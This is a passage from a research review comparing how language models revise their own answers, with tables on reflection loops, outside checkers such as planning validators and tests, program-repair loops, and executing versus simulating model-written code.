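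| Repaired in one round | 16.7% (6–35%) | 26.8% (20–34%) | 29.1% (22–37%) |
| Repaired with a hint about the location | 26.7% | 15.5% | 12.8% |
| Repaired within three rounds | 20.0% (8–39%) | 67.9% (60–75%) | 60.8% (53–69%) |

Repair did not require detection. Claude recognised a tenth of its errors but repaired almost three times as many, presumably because the request to check each step made it solve the problem again. GPT-3.5's high detection rate is hard to interpret, because Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. For the same reason, none of these figures measure how often the loops would turn right answers into wrong ones.

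The models generated the hints themselves, and these may often have pointed to the wrong step, whereas Tyen and colleagues used the true error locations. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with a hint and five without one.

The strongest model had the lowest repair rate after one round of self-critique. Li's explanation is that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weak models make more arithmetic slips. The one-round figures are too imprecise to establish the pattern, because three more repairs would have brought DeepSeek level with GPT-3.5.

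The results after three rounds are better evidence. If every round had the same chance of success as the first, three rounds would repair 61% of GPT-3.5's errors and 64% of Claude's, close to the measured 68% and 61%. For DeepSeek, the same calculation gives 42%, but it repaired only 20%, so its remaining errors seem to have been harder to repair.

That does not necessarily mean the errors were of a deeper kind. An accurate model solves the easy problems, so its wrong answers come from the problems it finds hardest. Mistakes in the answer key may also contribute, because they make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors and no revision can fix them. Li's classification of errors does not settle the question, since each model classified its own. A better test would give every model the same wrong solutions to correct.

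### Checklists that changed nothing

A model may also appear to check its work without really checking it. In a pilot experiment in *ReFlect*, Huang (2026) tested two open models with 70 to 72 billion parameters on ten problems from each of six areas, including competition mathematics, logic, financial tables and household planning. After every three steps, the model had to complete a checklist covering the current state, consistency with earlier steps, unsupported assumptions, the direction of the work, and whether to continue.

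Of 100 checklists completed by Qwen2.5-72B, 90 were boilerplate, in which the model reported no contradictions or unsupported assumptions and judged that it was on track and should continue. All the checklists from the household and financial tasks were boilerplate. Reflection changed the approach in one of Qwen's 60 runs, replacing one wrong answer with another, and in none of Llama-3.3-70B's 60 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be as high as 9% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

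The checklists also had drawbacks. Llama fell into endless repetition in 23% of runs, often after generating another question about whether its answer was correct, and 25% of its runs hit the output limit. Neither model solved any of the ten competition mathematics problems with the checklist, while Qwen solved one and Llama two without it. Differences of one or two problems mean little, but the checklist was not the best method in any area.

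The pilot tested one rigid form of reflection, in which the model wrote its reasoning and its audit in a single text. Self-Refine and the three-prompt method put the critique in a separate call, which can give the model a more specific instruction. The model in the pilot changed almost none of its answers, whereas GPT-3.5 changed far too many on CommonSenseQA. In both cases, the critique carried little information about whether the answer was right.

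### Satisfying a logical formula

On SAT, self-correction worked well for all five models that Stav and colleagues tested. It removed about two thirds of the errors on average and damaged at most 2.1% of all items. The repair rates below are calculated from their published counts. The last column is the share of formulas that two independent attempts would solve if a perfect checker chose between them and every formula were equally hard.

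| Model | First answer | After revision | Repair rate | Two attempts, perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 58% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

The stronger models repaired a larger share of their errors here, the opposite of what Li found, although Gemini 3 Pro had only seven errors to repair. Revision did about as well as a second attempt with a perfect judge, and better for Mistral Large, so the gains can't come just from having another try.

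A plausible explanation is that answers are easy to check. One of the test formulas has 19 variables and 40 clauses, such as "x14 or x19", and an assignment has to make every clause true. There are 524,288 possible assignments. If the formula were random, only about one in 600 would satisfy all the clauses, so a lucky guess is unlikely. But checking an assignment takes at most 119 look-ups, and these are independent, so an error in one does not spread to the next as it would in a long calculation.

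The check also shows where an assignment goes wrong. If x14 and x19 are both false, the first clause fails, so one of them has to change. That change may break another clause, but the search is now much narrower. SAT thus gives the model something like the error location that Tyen and colleagues had to supply. A correct assignment passes all 40 clauses, which is a concrete reason to keep it.

### Questions that are harder to check

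Stav and colleagues also used BBEH and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level academic questions. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | BBEH, short answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | +8.6 | −1.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3.2 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +11.7 | +3.8 | +6.5 |
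| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | +5.2 | +5.8 | +7.0 |
| Gemini Pro | +1.4 | +1.1 | +1.2 |

Thirteen of the 15 changes are gains, nine of them statistically significant, which contradicts any general claim that self-correction lowers accuracy. But in some cases with a net gain, revision also made many correct answers wrong. On HLE, Claude Haiku first answered 22 of 200 questions correctly. Revision made 17 of those answers wrong and corrected 22 others. Its second answer was almost independent of its first, so the critique did little to preserve correct answers.

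Within BBEH, gains were larger on kinds of problems that two other language models had rated as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65 across 23 kinds). Accuracy rose by 10 points on counting objects and fell by 4 on recommending films. But the largest gain, 16 points, was on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, which were rated below average for verifiability. Gains also tended to be larger on problems that needed more reasoning, perhaps because the second pass let the model reason further.

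*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* reports a larger and more evenly divided set of results, covering 29 open models on three benchmarks. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-benchmark combinations. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a text, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from given correlations. On Corr2Cause, revision raised one Qwen coding model's accuracy from 56% to 84% and lowered another's from 82% to 40%.

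The wording of the revision prompt explains some of this variation. In a test of 11 models on BoolQ, all five wordings lowered average accuracy, but a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. Stronger encouragement to switch answers increased changes from right to wrong more than changes from wrong to right.

### What a fairer baseline would add

The SAT result has the same weakness that Huang and colleagues found in the concept-writing task. The first prompt only told the model to analyse the formula and give an assignment, while the revision prompt told it to "Check each clause one by one" and write out the result. Stav and colleagues kept new facts and constraints out of the revision prompt, but this instruction still gave the model a method. If the first prompt included the same instruction, the model might find and fix its errors in one pass.

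Revision also used more computation, since writing out 40 checks takes many tokens. Stav and colleagues did not test sampling or self-consistency. For multiple-choice questions, revision could be compared with a majority vote over as many answers as the loop has calls. Voting suits SAT poorly because two correct assignments may differ. It would be better to compare revision on SAT with one longer attempt that uses the same total number of tokens, or with having the model check several fresh assignments and choose one. If revision still did better, the benefit would have to come from working on an existing answer.

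Very large gains can also mean that something other than reasoning held back the first attempt. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17% to 43% on GSM8K. GPT-3.5, an older model, had scored 76% on its first attempt in 2023, so Llama's low first score is probably due as much to a restrictive prompt or a short output limit as to bad reasoning.

Sometimes the grading program can't read a model's first answer. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) splits each change in accuracy between questions where the program could read both the first and revised answers and questions where it could read only one. Self-correction appeared to lower accuracy when the prompts often led to cut-off revisions. With improved prompts, the same models appeared to gain on the same tasks because the revisions now supplied answers that had been missing. The change from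 questions with two readable answers was small in both cases.

To test this further, Chen and colleagues forced the models to end their existing reasoning with a readable answer. This closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the part from readable answers. In a smaller test of two much larger models, revision raised accuracy by up to 27.5 points, and none of the net gain came from questions where both answers were readable. Only the smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, often changed the substance of their answers, and many of those changes made the answers worse.

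Huang and colleagues added formatting instructions to their GSM8K and CommonSenseQA prompts, which makes this problem less likely there. Chen and colleagues tested no task as easy to check as SAT, so their result doesn't rule out real repairs on problems that are that easy to check. We don't have a figure for how many of the repaired SAT assignments were at first incomplete or unreadable.

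## Experiments that change who checks the answer

A reflection loop can fail because its critiques mislead the model or because its checker misjudges answers. Researchers can tell these causes apart by having the same model propose every answer and changing only the checker.

### GPT-4 with itself or a program as checker

Stechly and colleagues ran the clearest early experiment of this kind. The Game of 24 and graph-colouring figures used above to test the acceptance formula also come from it. GPT-4 proposed all the answers, and either GPT-4, in a separate call, or a sound program checked them. After each rejection, the next prompt included the feedback and all attempts so far, for up to 15 rounds.

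The experiment also included two planning tasks, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. Mystery Blocksworld is the same game with misleading names, such as an action called "succumb" that requires a condition called "pain". The new names make no difference to an ordinary planning program. A program called VAL checked each plan by carrying out its actions in order and testing whether each action was possible and whether the plan reached the goal.

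The table shows how many problems out of 100 each method solved.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks and critiques | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program says only that the answer is wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program reports the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program reports every error | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
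| Resampling, program checks 15 answers | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Resampling, program checks 25 answers | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers, no checker | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-critique did the most harm on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected 95.8% and 97.1% of correct answers, respectively. If the checker is instead a program that accepts every correct answer, the loop stops as soon as one appears, so it can't score lower than the initial answers alone.

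Self-checking can also help, as it did in Blocksworld. There GPT-4 rejected only 15.5% of correct plans and accepted 18.6% of incorrect ones, and it solved 15 more problems with the self-checking loop than with its first answers alone.

Extra guesses barely helped without a checker, as the last row shows. A checker can only select from the model's guesses, and on Mystery Blocksworld, 25 guesses per problem included a correct plan for only 14 problems.

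### Invented connections

GPT-4's critiques of colourings often misdescribed the graph or its colours. When it judged 100 correct colourings, it invented a connection in 72 cases and misstated a colour in 29. It typically claimed, wrongly, that two points of the same colour were connected. With random colourings, it invented connections in only 26 of 100 cases. About half the connections in those graphs joined two points of the same colour, so even a guess would often have found a real error.

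In the Game of 24, GPT-4 correctly rejected 95.5% of random expressions but calculated the right value for only 48.8% of them. It could correctly reject an expression even after miscalculating its value, because any result other than 24 leads to rejection. But the wrong value can end up in the next prompt, which makes the feedback inaccurate.

### What richer feedback added

On three of the four tasks, the level of detail in the program's feedback changed the score by at most four problems out of 100, which could easily be chance. On graph colouring, resampling without feedback did as well as any level of feedback, and it uses fewer tokens because the prompt doesn't grow from round to round. Most of the difference between 2 and 40 solved graphs therefore comes from having a checker that recognises a correct colouring.

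Stechly and colleagues extend this conclusion to all their tasks, but their Blocksworld results contradict it. Naming the first impossible action raised the score from 60 to 87, while resampling reached only 72 even with 25 guesses. These gaps are too large to be chance. Naming the action probably helps because it shows where the plan fails, much like the true error locations that Tyen and colleagues supplied. In graph colouring, by contrast, changing the colour of one point may cause new conflicts elsewhere.

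The rates are out of date because Stechly and colleagues used GPT-4-0613, a version from June 2023, and newer models have improved their answers to SAT problems without outside feedback. But any claim about the value of critiques still needs a comparison with resampling.

### LLM-Modulo: the model proposes, programs decide

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, turned such results into a general design:

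1. The language model proposes a complete plan.
2. Several critics each check one aspect of it. Hard critics test correctness, such as the order of actions, the timing or the budget, and have to be sound. Soft critics judge style or preferences and may be language models.
3. If all the hard critics accept, the system returns the plan. Otherwise a control program combines their feedback into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

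Every plan the system returns satisfies the hard critics, however unreliable the model is, but the system finds such a plan only if the model eventually proposes one. With VAL as the critic, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% in a package-delivery domain, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. On a travel-planning benchmark, ten rounds with automatic critics raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 0.7% to about 4%.

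A conventional planner can solve Blocksworld directly, and Kambhampati and colleagues agree that, where such a planner exists, it can take orders of magnitude less computation. They see the main use of their approach in problems that no single solver covers, such as planning a trip around a budget, opening times and personal wishes. A developer can add a critic for each requirement without building a solver for all of them together.

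The guarantee covers only what the critics check. Kambhampati and colleagues let the language model help write critics and describe the rules of a new domain, but human experts review the rules. If a rule is wrong, a plan can pass every check and still fail when someone carries it out.

The design also doesn't depend on the claim in the title, because a model that proposes better plans needs fewer rounds. In the same paper, Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of 600 Blocksworld problems in a single attempt.

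### Repairing programs without knowing their purpose

Program repair rarely has a complete checker. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) studied an extreme case in which the model has no checker at all. They repeatedly asked a model to fix any bugs in correct and incorrect C++ programs that people had submitted for 20 competition problems. The prompt contained the latest version of the program but not the problem statement, test results or earlier versions. Hidden tests later determined which versions were correct.

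The model either rewrote the whole program or replaced one passage containing what it labeled the most important bug. The table gives average rates per round when the model always picked its most probable next token.

| Model and type of edit | Damage rate, runs that began with a correct program | Repair rate, runs that began with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one passage | 29.3% | 2.3% |
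| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole program | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one passage | 42.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole program | 9.9% | 1.9% |

Both models are small, and the task is partly unfair because the code may not reveal what the program is supposed to do. For example, a program that adds two numbers is wrong if the problem asks for their product. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when someone asks for fixes without explaining the goal than of how well models debug in general.

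The loops often ended in cycles. In one, Gemini changed a length from *l* − *k* + 1 to *l* − *k*, then changed it back in the next round, with a confident explanation each time. Because the prompt contained only the latest version and the model did not sample randomly, any version that appeared twice would keep reappearing. Some cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so the result depended on when the loop stopped. Cycles were much more common when the model edited one passage at a time.

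### An internal signal for "buggy code"

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked for the cause of these edits inside Qwen2.5-7B. They asked the model whether each program contained a bug, and kept the programs for which it was more than 90% confident in either "yes" or "no". They averaged the numbers that one of the model's layers computed for each of these two groups, and took the difference between the averages. This difference is a direction that they could add to or subtract from the model's computation while it ran.

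Subtracting half of this difference stopped the model from editing at all, so it left every correct program intact but repaired none of the wrong ones. With a stronger subtraction, it said that a program that prints "Hello, Word!" was correct. Adding the difference made the model report more bugs, and it often tried to replace code that was not in the program.

The direction comes from the model's own verdicts, right or wrong. It therefore controls how readily the model edits but does not make it better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

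Instructions can have a similar effect on much stronger models working as agents, which run commands and edit files in a loop. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real bug reports for software in which the bugs were already fixed. The agents still changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases. Many of these changes may have been harmless, since the test counted every edit to executable code.

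Prompting agents to reproduce the bug first, and to change nothing if it was gone, greatly reduced these edits. But it also made agents more likely to leave the software unchanged when an earlier fix was incomplete or wrong.

| Share of cases in which the agent changed nothing | Usual prompt | Prompt that allows no change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug already fixed | 65.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug not properly fixed | 70.7% | 81.3% |
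| GPT-5.4 mini, bug already fixed | 60.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug not properly fixed | 77.3% | 93.6% |

With either prompt, both agents left broken software alone at least as often as correct software. The two sets of cases are not identical, so small differences mean little, but the results show no sign that the agents could tell broken software from correct. More reasoning effort barely changed GPT-5.4 mini's behaviour.

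### How often current agents lose a correct program

Agents that know the goal and can run tests do much less damage than the blind loops. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) studied what agents do after they have solved a task. The researchers saved the software after every step and later ran the benchmark's official tests, which the agents never saw, on each version.

Of the runs in which GPT-6 Luna produced a correct version of the program, it kept the program correct to the end in 88%, broke and then repaired it in 8%, and finished with a wrong version in 4%. Across all the models and benchmarks, between 1% and 8% of such runs ended with a wrong version. The agents kept working long after reaching a correct version, but they spent most of those steps testing and reading code. For most agents, only 2% to 6% of the later steps edited the program.

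This does not isolate the effect of testing, because the agents also had a description of the bug, used mostly stronger models, and could decide when to stop.

### Test reports about the wrong version

Accurate test results can do harm if they describe an earlier version of the program. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) first had Qwen2.5-7B revise faulty solutions to 30 HumanEval problems three times, whether or not the program was already correct. When the model received detailed and current test results, 82.0% of programs were correct after one revision but only 67.3% after two, even though the share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7%. When the model learned only whether the tests had passed, accuracy stayed at 70% after both revisions, so repetition alone does not explain the loss.

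In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues started every run from the same correct programs and varied only the accompanying text. Some prompts included a failure report from an earlier, incorrect version of the program, presented as if it described the current one. The model could return the program unchanged.

| Text in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, correct programs broken | Qwen2.5-14B, correct programs broken |
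|---|---|---|
| Current test report | 5 of 135 | 4 of 135 |
| Outdated failure report | 12 of 135 | 34 of 135 |
| Neutral text of similar length | 2 of 135 | 17 of 135 |

One program had to shift every letter by four places. An earlier version had shifted them by 12. When the prompt included the earlier version's failure report, the 7B model changed the correct 4 back to 12 in all five attempts.

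For the larger model, the difference between outdated and current reports is statistically significant, but the difference between outdated reports and neutral text is not. Part of the damage may therefore come from a long, irrelevant text in the prompt.

The proposed remedy attaches a fingerprint of the program's exact text to every test report. Before the next revision, the control program compares this fingerprint with the current version's and discards the report if they differ. It also keeps the last version that passed, so a failed revision cannot overwrite it.

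This system also accepted a change only if it passed additional tests. In a trial with the 7B model, it reduced the number of broken programs from 13 of 135 to none, but all 13 came from three problems, and the number of wrong programs repaired fell from 100 to 93 of 135. The trial did not meet the success criterion that Gao and colleagues had set in advance. Tests on 24 bugs from real Python projects were inconclusive because the agents completed too few repairs.

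### Comparing ways to stop

The table compares checkers on the 900 recorded runs of the first experiment. Each rule stops at the first version it accepts, and hidden tests then show whether that version was right.

| Who accepts the program | Runs with an accepted program | Wrong among those accepted | Runs with an accepted, correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote it | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% |
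| A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% | 4.6% | 75.8% |
| The writer, plus tests it can see | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% |
| Separate tests it cannot see | 78.8% | 0% | 78.8% |

The model that wrote the program accepted almost everything. The larger model was far more accurate, and tests were more accurate still. The zero in the last row makes the tests look better than they are, because the separate tests and the hidden ones come from the same collection. Gao and colleagues also calculate that, with only 30 problems, the true error rate could be as high as 9.5%.

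### What incomplete tests guarantee

Unlike a sound verifier, a set of tests guarantees only that the program gave the expected results on the inputs tested, so it may accept wrong programs. Faulty tests may also reject correct programs, as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out.

False acceptances limit the accuracy that resampling can reach, as the acceptance formula implies. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that no amount of computation can raise this limit. On HumanEval and MBPP, weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, so even with resampling they could not match a sufficiently strong model's first-attempt accuracy. When wrong submissions were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

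A program can also pass every current test and fail when the software around it changes. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that repaired a library for scheduled tasks. The agent's change passed the tests but fixed only the symptoms they covered, whereas the developers had changed a name throughout the module. When later code used the new name, eight of ten tests failed with the agent's version and none failed with the developers' version.

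False rejections can be just as damaging when a model keeps revising its answer. Ozer and colleagues report a case in which a model had to name a brewery in Escondido, California. It answered "Stone Brewing Co.", but the answer key listed "Stone Brewing" and the comparison program required an exact match. The model tried four more times to correct this supposed mistake, then ran out of steps without giving an answer.

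### Agents that can repair a failure but don't notice it

Once a program is in use, something has to detect when it stops working. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs that play games, manage servers or compile reports without the agent's further involvement. The agents also wrote checks to raise an alarm if a program's assumptions no longer held. The researchers then changed the environment while keeping the task possible, and counted a failure whenever a program's score fell by more than half.

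For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, the checks missed 52% of failures in the arcade game Seaquest, 64% in server management and 89% in the reporting task. In another game, Craftax, they caught all eight failures. One Seaquest program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one when the submarine reached a diver. After the change, the divers swam away from the submarine, so the program never reached one again and the check never ran.

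Codex repaired most of these failures once the researchers called it, even though they did not tell it what had changed. It repaired 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest, all 37 in server management and all 55 in the reporting task. The agent had outside feedback, because it could run its program in the changed environment. A repair counted if the program regained half its original score, but the reporting task required every field to be correct.

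The failures were not hard to detect, since a simple rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half the normal level missed less than 10% of them in both Seaquest and server management. When the instructions explained that only an alarm would call Codex back, the share of failures its checks missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in the reporting task. Given the same explanation, three open models still missed 84% to 100% of failures in the reporting task.

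In simulated ten-day deployments, failing Seaquest programs kept 35% of their normal output if nobody called the agent, Codex, 46% with Codex's own checks, and 81% with an outside monitor. Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer but keeping Codex's checks added only one percentage point. However, the monitor also raised an alarm after most changes that did no serious harm.

### A second model as critic

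If a model overlooks its own mistakes, another model might notice them. Ozer and colleagues saw a model miss its own mistake in their Reflexion experiments. The model had to write a function that adds up the squares of the positive odd numbers in a list. After a failed test, it wrote in its note that the function should "double the difference" of the numbers, and its next version tried to do that.

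*MAR* replaces the single note with a debate. Several critics with different roles, such as a senior engineer and a tester, each explain the failure and respond to one another. A judge then combines their views into one note. The critics, the judge and the model that writes the answers are all GPT-3.5, so the experiment tests different prompts rather than different models.

MAR raised accuracy from 44% to 47% on 100 HotPotQA questions and from 76.4% to 82.6% on HumanEval. It needed about three times as many model calls as Reflexion. Ozer and colleagues did not compare it with resampling.

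The HumanEval comparison may also favour MAR because MAR was allowed three attempts and the Reflexion baseline only two. Reflexion's one retry raised accuracy from 67.1% to 76.4%, fixing 28% of the failures. If a second retry had fixed the same share of the remaining failures, Reflexion would have reached 83.1% without any debate. Those problems were probably harder, so this estimate is somewhat too high, but the extra attempt could explain most of MAR's gain.

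Using a different model does not guarantee independent judgement either. Suppose a program is accepted only if two checkers both accept it, and that they accept wrong programs at rates *g*₁ and *g*₂. The chance that a wrong program passes both is

$$g_1g_2+D$$

where *D* is zero if their mistakes are independent and positive if they tend to accept the same wrong programs. Gao and colleagues estimated *D* at 0.06 for the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, with a wide margin of error. If each accepted 10% of wrong programs, both would then accept 7% of them, compared with 1% if their mistakes were independent.

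DeepSeek-Coder, which comes from a different developer, made mistakes that were almost uncorrelated with those of the larger Qwen model, but it was much worse at judging programs. When each checker accepted the 70% of programs it rated highest, 24% of the programs DeepSeek-Coder accepted were wrong, compared with 4% for the larger Qwen model.

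## Experiments that compare text, simulated code and executed code

An outside program can do the computation as well as check the answer. Running code that the model writes often greatly raises accuracy on exact tasks, but only a carefully designed experiment can show whether the gain comes from writing the code or from running it.

### Programs in place of written calculations

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method at almost the same time. Worked examples in the prompt show the model how to write a solution as a short Python program with meaningful variable names. For a question about buying bagels, the program stores the prices and quantities, multiplies and subtracts, so the model doesn't have to calculate the result.

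With Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.6% with chain of thought to 72.0% with PAL. The gap was much larger when the researchers replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, with chain of thought scoring about 23% and PAL about 61%. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the written reasoning was nearly the same with small and large numbers, so most of the failures with large numbers were probably arithmetic errors. Chen, Ma and colleagues found an average gain of about 12 percentage points on eight sets of mathematical and financial questions.

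In these comparisons, the model writes code instead of sentences and Python does the calculation instead of the model, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. Writing code might help even if nobody runs it, because the model has to define each quantity and put the steps in order. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) has the same problem. It found that ordinary models with repeated access to an interpreter could match or beat reasoning models.

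Gao, Madaan and colleagues tried to separate the two by having Codex write the program and then give the answer itself. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 23.2%. Unlike a step in a chain of thought, a line such as `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` contains no intermediate result, so the model apparently had to do all the arithmetic at once when it wrote the answer. The test therefore shows that an unexecuted program is a poor substitute for written working, but it doesn't measure how well a model can simulate a program step by step.

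### Three routes to an answer

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, added the missing comparison. Each model tried every problem in three ways:

- **Text:** the model reasons in ordinary language and may not write code.
- **Simulation:** the model writes a Python program, works through it in text and gives the answer.
- **Execution:** Python runs the program that the model wrote for the simulation.

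Text and simulation differ in whether the model reasons from a program, while simulation and execution differ only in what carries the program out.

A small example of dynamic programming, which solves a problem by first solving smaller versions of it, shows how the routes work. Suppose there are coins worth 1, 3 and 4, and the task is to make 6 with as few coins as possible. The best way to make any amount is to add one coin to the best way of making a smaller amount:

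| Amount | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest coins | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In text, the model might fill in this table, or it might take the largest coin first and get 4 + 1 + 1, which is one coin too many. For the other two routes, it could write this program:

```python
best = [0]
for a in range(1, 7):
    best.append(1 + min(best[a - c] for c in [1, 3, 4] if c <= a))
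print(best[6])
```

In the simulation, the model goes through the loop and writes down each new value. If it writes 2 instead of 1 for the amount 3, it ends up with three coins for the amount 6. Python computes the values correctly and prints 2. But if the model had written a program that always takes the largest coin, Python would print 3, whereas a model simulating that program might give the better answer, 3 + 3.

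The study used 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, graph problems, dynamic programming and hard optimisation problems. Six models attempted 1,113 problems three times each, for a total of 20,034 comparisons. The models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral's Codestral and Mixtral 8x22B, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Route | Accuracy | Difference from the row above | 95% confidence interval |
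|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 17.21% | – | – |
| Simulation | 17.37% | +0.15 points | −0.30 to +0.61 |
| Execution | 48.84% | +31.47 points | +29.20 to +33.71 |

Writing code made almost no difference until Python ran it. Execution also kept its accuracy better as problems grew harder.

### Where the 31 points come from

Tong and colleagues break the gap between simulation and execution into two parts. Let *C* be the event that running the program gives the right answer. Let *e* be the chance that the simulation is wrong when the program is right, and *r* the chance that the simulation is right when the program is wrong or fails to run. (This *r* is not the repair rate of a reflection loop.)

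Execution gives a wrong answer exactly when *C* does not occur:

$$R_{\text{exec}}=\Pr(\text{not }C)$$

Simulation gives a wrong answer if the model slips on a right program, or if it fails to recover from a wrong one:

$$R_{\text{sim}}=\Pr(C)\,e+\Pr(\text{not }C)(1-r)$$

Subtracting the first risk from the second leaves

$$R_{\text{sim}}-R_{\text{exec}}=\Pr(C)\,e-\Pr(\text{not }C)\,r$$

Only execution was right in 33.08% of all attempts (the first term), and only simulation was right in 1.61% (the second term). The difference is the measured gap of 31.47 percentage points.

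The published figures also give the full breakdown:

| Share of all attempts | Simulation right | Simulation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution right | 15.76% | 33.08% | 48.84% |
| Execution wrong | 1.61% | 49.55% | 51.16% |
| Total | 17.37% | 82.63% | 100% |

From this table, *e* is 33.08 ÷ 48.84, or about 68%, and *r* is 1.61 ÷ 51.16, or about 3%. Even when a model had written a correct program, it failed to work out the program's result about two thirds of the time. It rarely reached the right answer after writing a wrong program, and in some of those cases it may have ignored its code and solved the problem directly.

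The formula holds for any model and any task, so it can't show by itself that executing code is better than simulating it. Simulation does better if a model simulates accurately but often writes faulty programs whose errors it can recover from.

### Does the form of the reasoning matter?

The narrow interval around +0.15 points rules out a large average benefit from writing code without running it, at least for these models and prompts. It doesn't show that the models reasoned equally well in both forms, because a model in the simulation could write a program, ignore it and solve the problem as it would in text.

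Tong and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the small difference. It treats the executor as a linear predictor that receives the information needed for the answer along with irrelevant details of wording. Its expected squared error is

$$R=R_{\text{core}}+v^{\top}\Sigma v$$

Here *R*<sub>core</sub> is the same for code and text, Σ measures how much the irrelevant wording varies, and *v* is how strongly the predictor reacts to it. The theorem assumes that text has all the irrelevant variation of code and more, so the second term is at least as large for text and code can't do worse. But it also assumes that text contains no useful information that the code lacks, which is the main point in dispute.

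In a more direct test, models translated their programs into ordinary language, and then received the question with either this translation or their original text reasoning. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, which Tong and colleagues take as evidence that the code had preserved the relevant information. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, scored lower with the translation in every published comparison. With ten examples in the translation prompt, its accuracy was 52.0% with the translation, 56.5% with the original reasoning and 39.0% with the question alone. With fewer examples, its accuracy was 5.7 to 13.3 percentage points lower with the translation than with the original reasoning. The code may have lacked some information, or the translation may have lost it.

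### Libraries, impossible scores and newer models

When executed, the programs could use libraries such as SciPy and PuLP, which can pass an optimisation problem to a ready-made solver. Such a program describes the problem but contains almost none of the search. To simulate it, the model has to do the solver's work in text, which is much harder than following a loop. The six tasks that the study classes as NP-hard had the largest gap, at 53.0 points, and account for about 54% of the overall difference. If many of those programs called a solver, part of the gain comes from the solver's algorithm, as with the solver on permutation puzzles, and not from running the model's own steps accurately.

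On ten of the 40 tasks, every model scored zero by every route. These include sorting, which Python can do with a single built-in function, so the cause is probably the required answer format or the grading. The zeros don't favour any route. Without those tasks, the scores would be about 19% for text, 19% for simulation and 54% for execution.

All the answers were also easy to check automatically, and the six models were small, old or both. The appendix reports smaller tests of stronger models and models specialised in coding, but the published percentages are based on a different number of answers for each route. This is apparently because they leave out answers that the grading program could not read. The table also shows results out of all 350 problems, with missing answers counted as wrong.

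| Model | Text | Simulation | Execution | Same order, missing answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 41.4% | 54.0% | 42.6%, 41.4%, 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 73.4% | 77.5% | 49.7%, 33.1%, 30.6% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 47.7% | 47.7% | 56.0% | 47.7%, 47.7%, 45.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30.2% | 26.9% | 56.2% | 29.7%, 26.9%, 48.0% |

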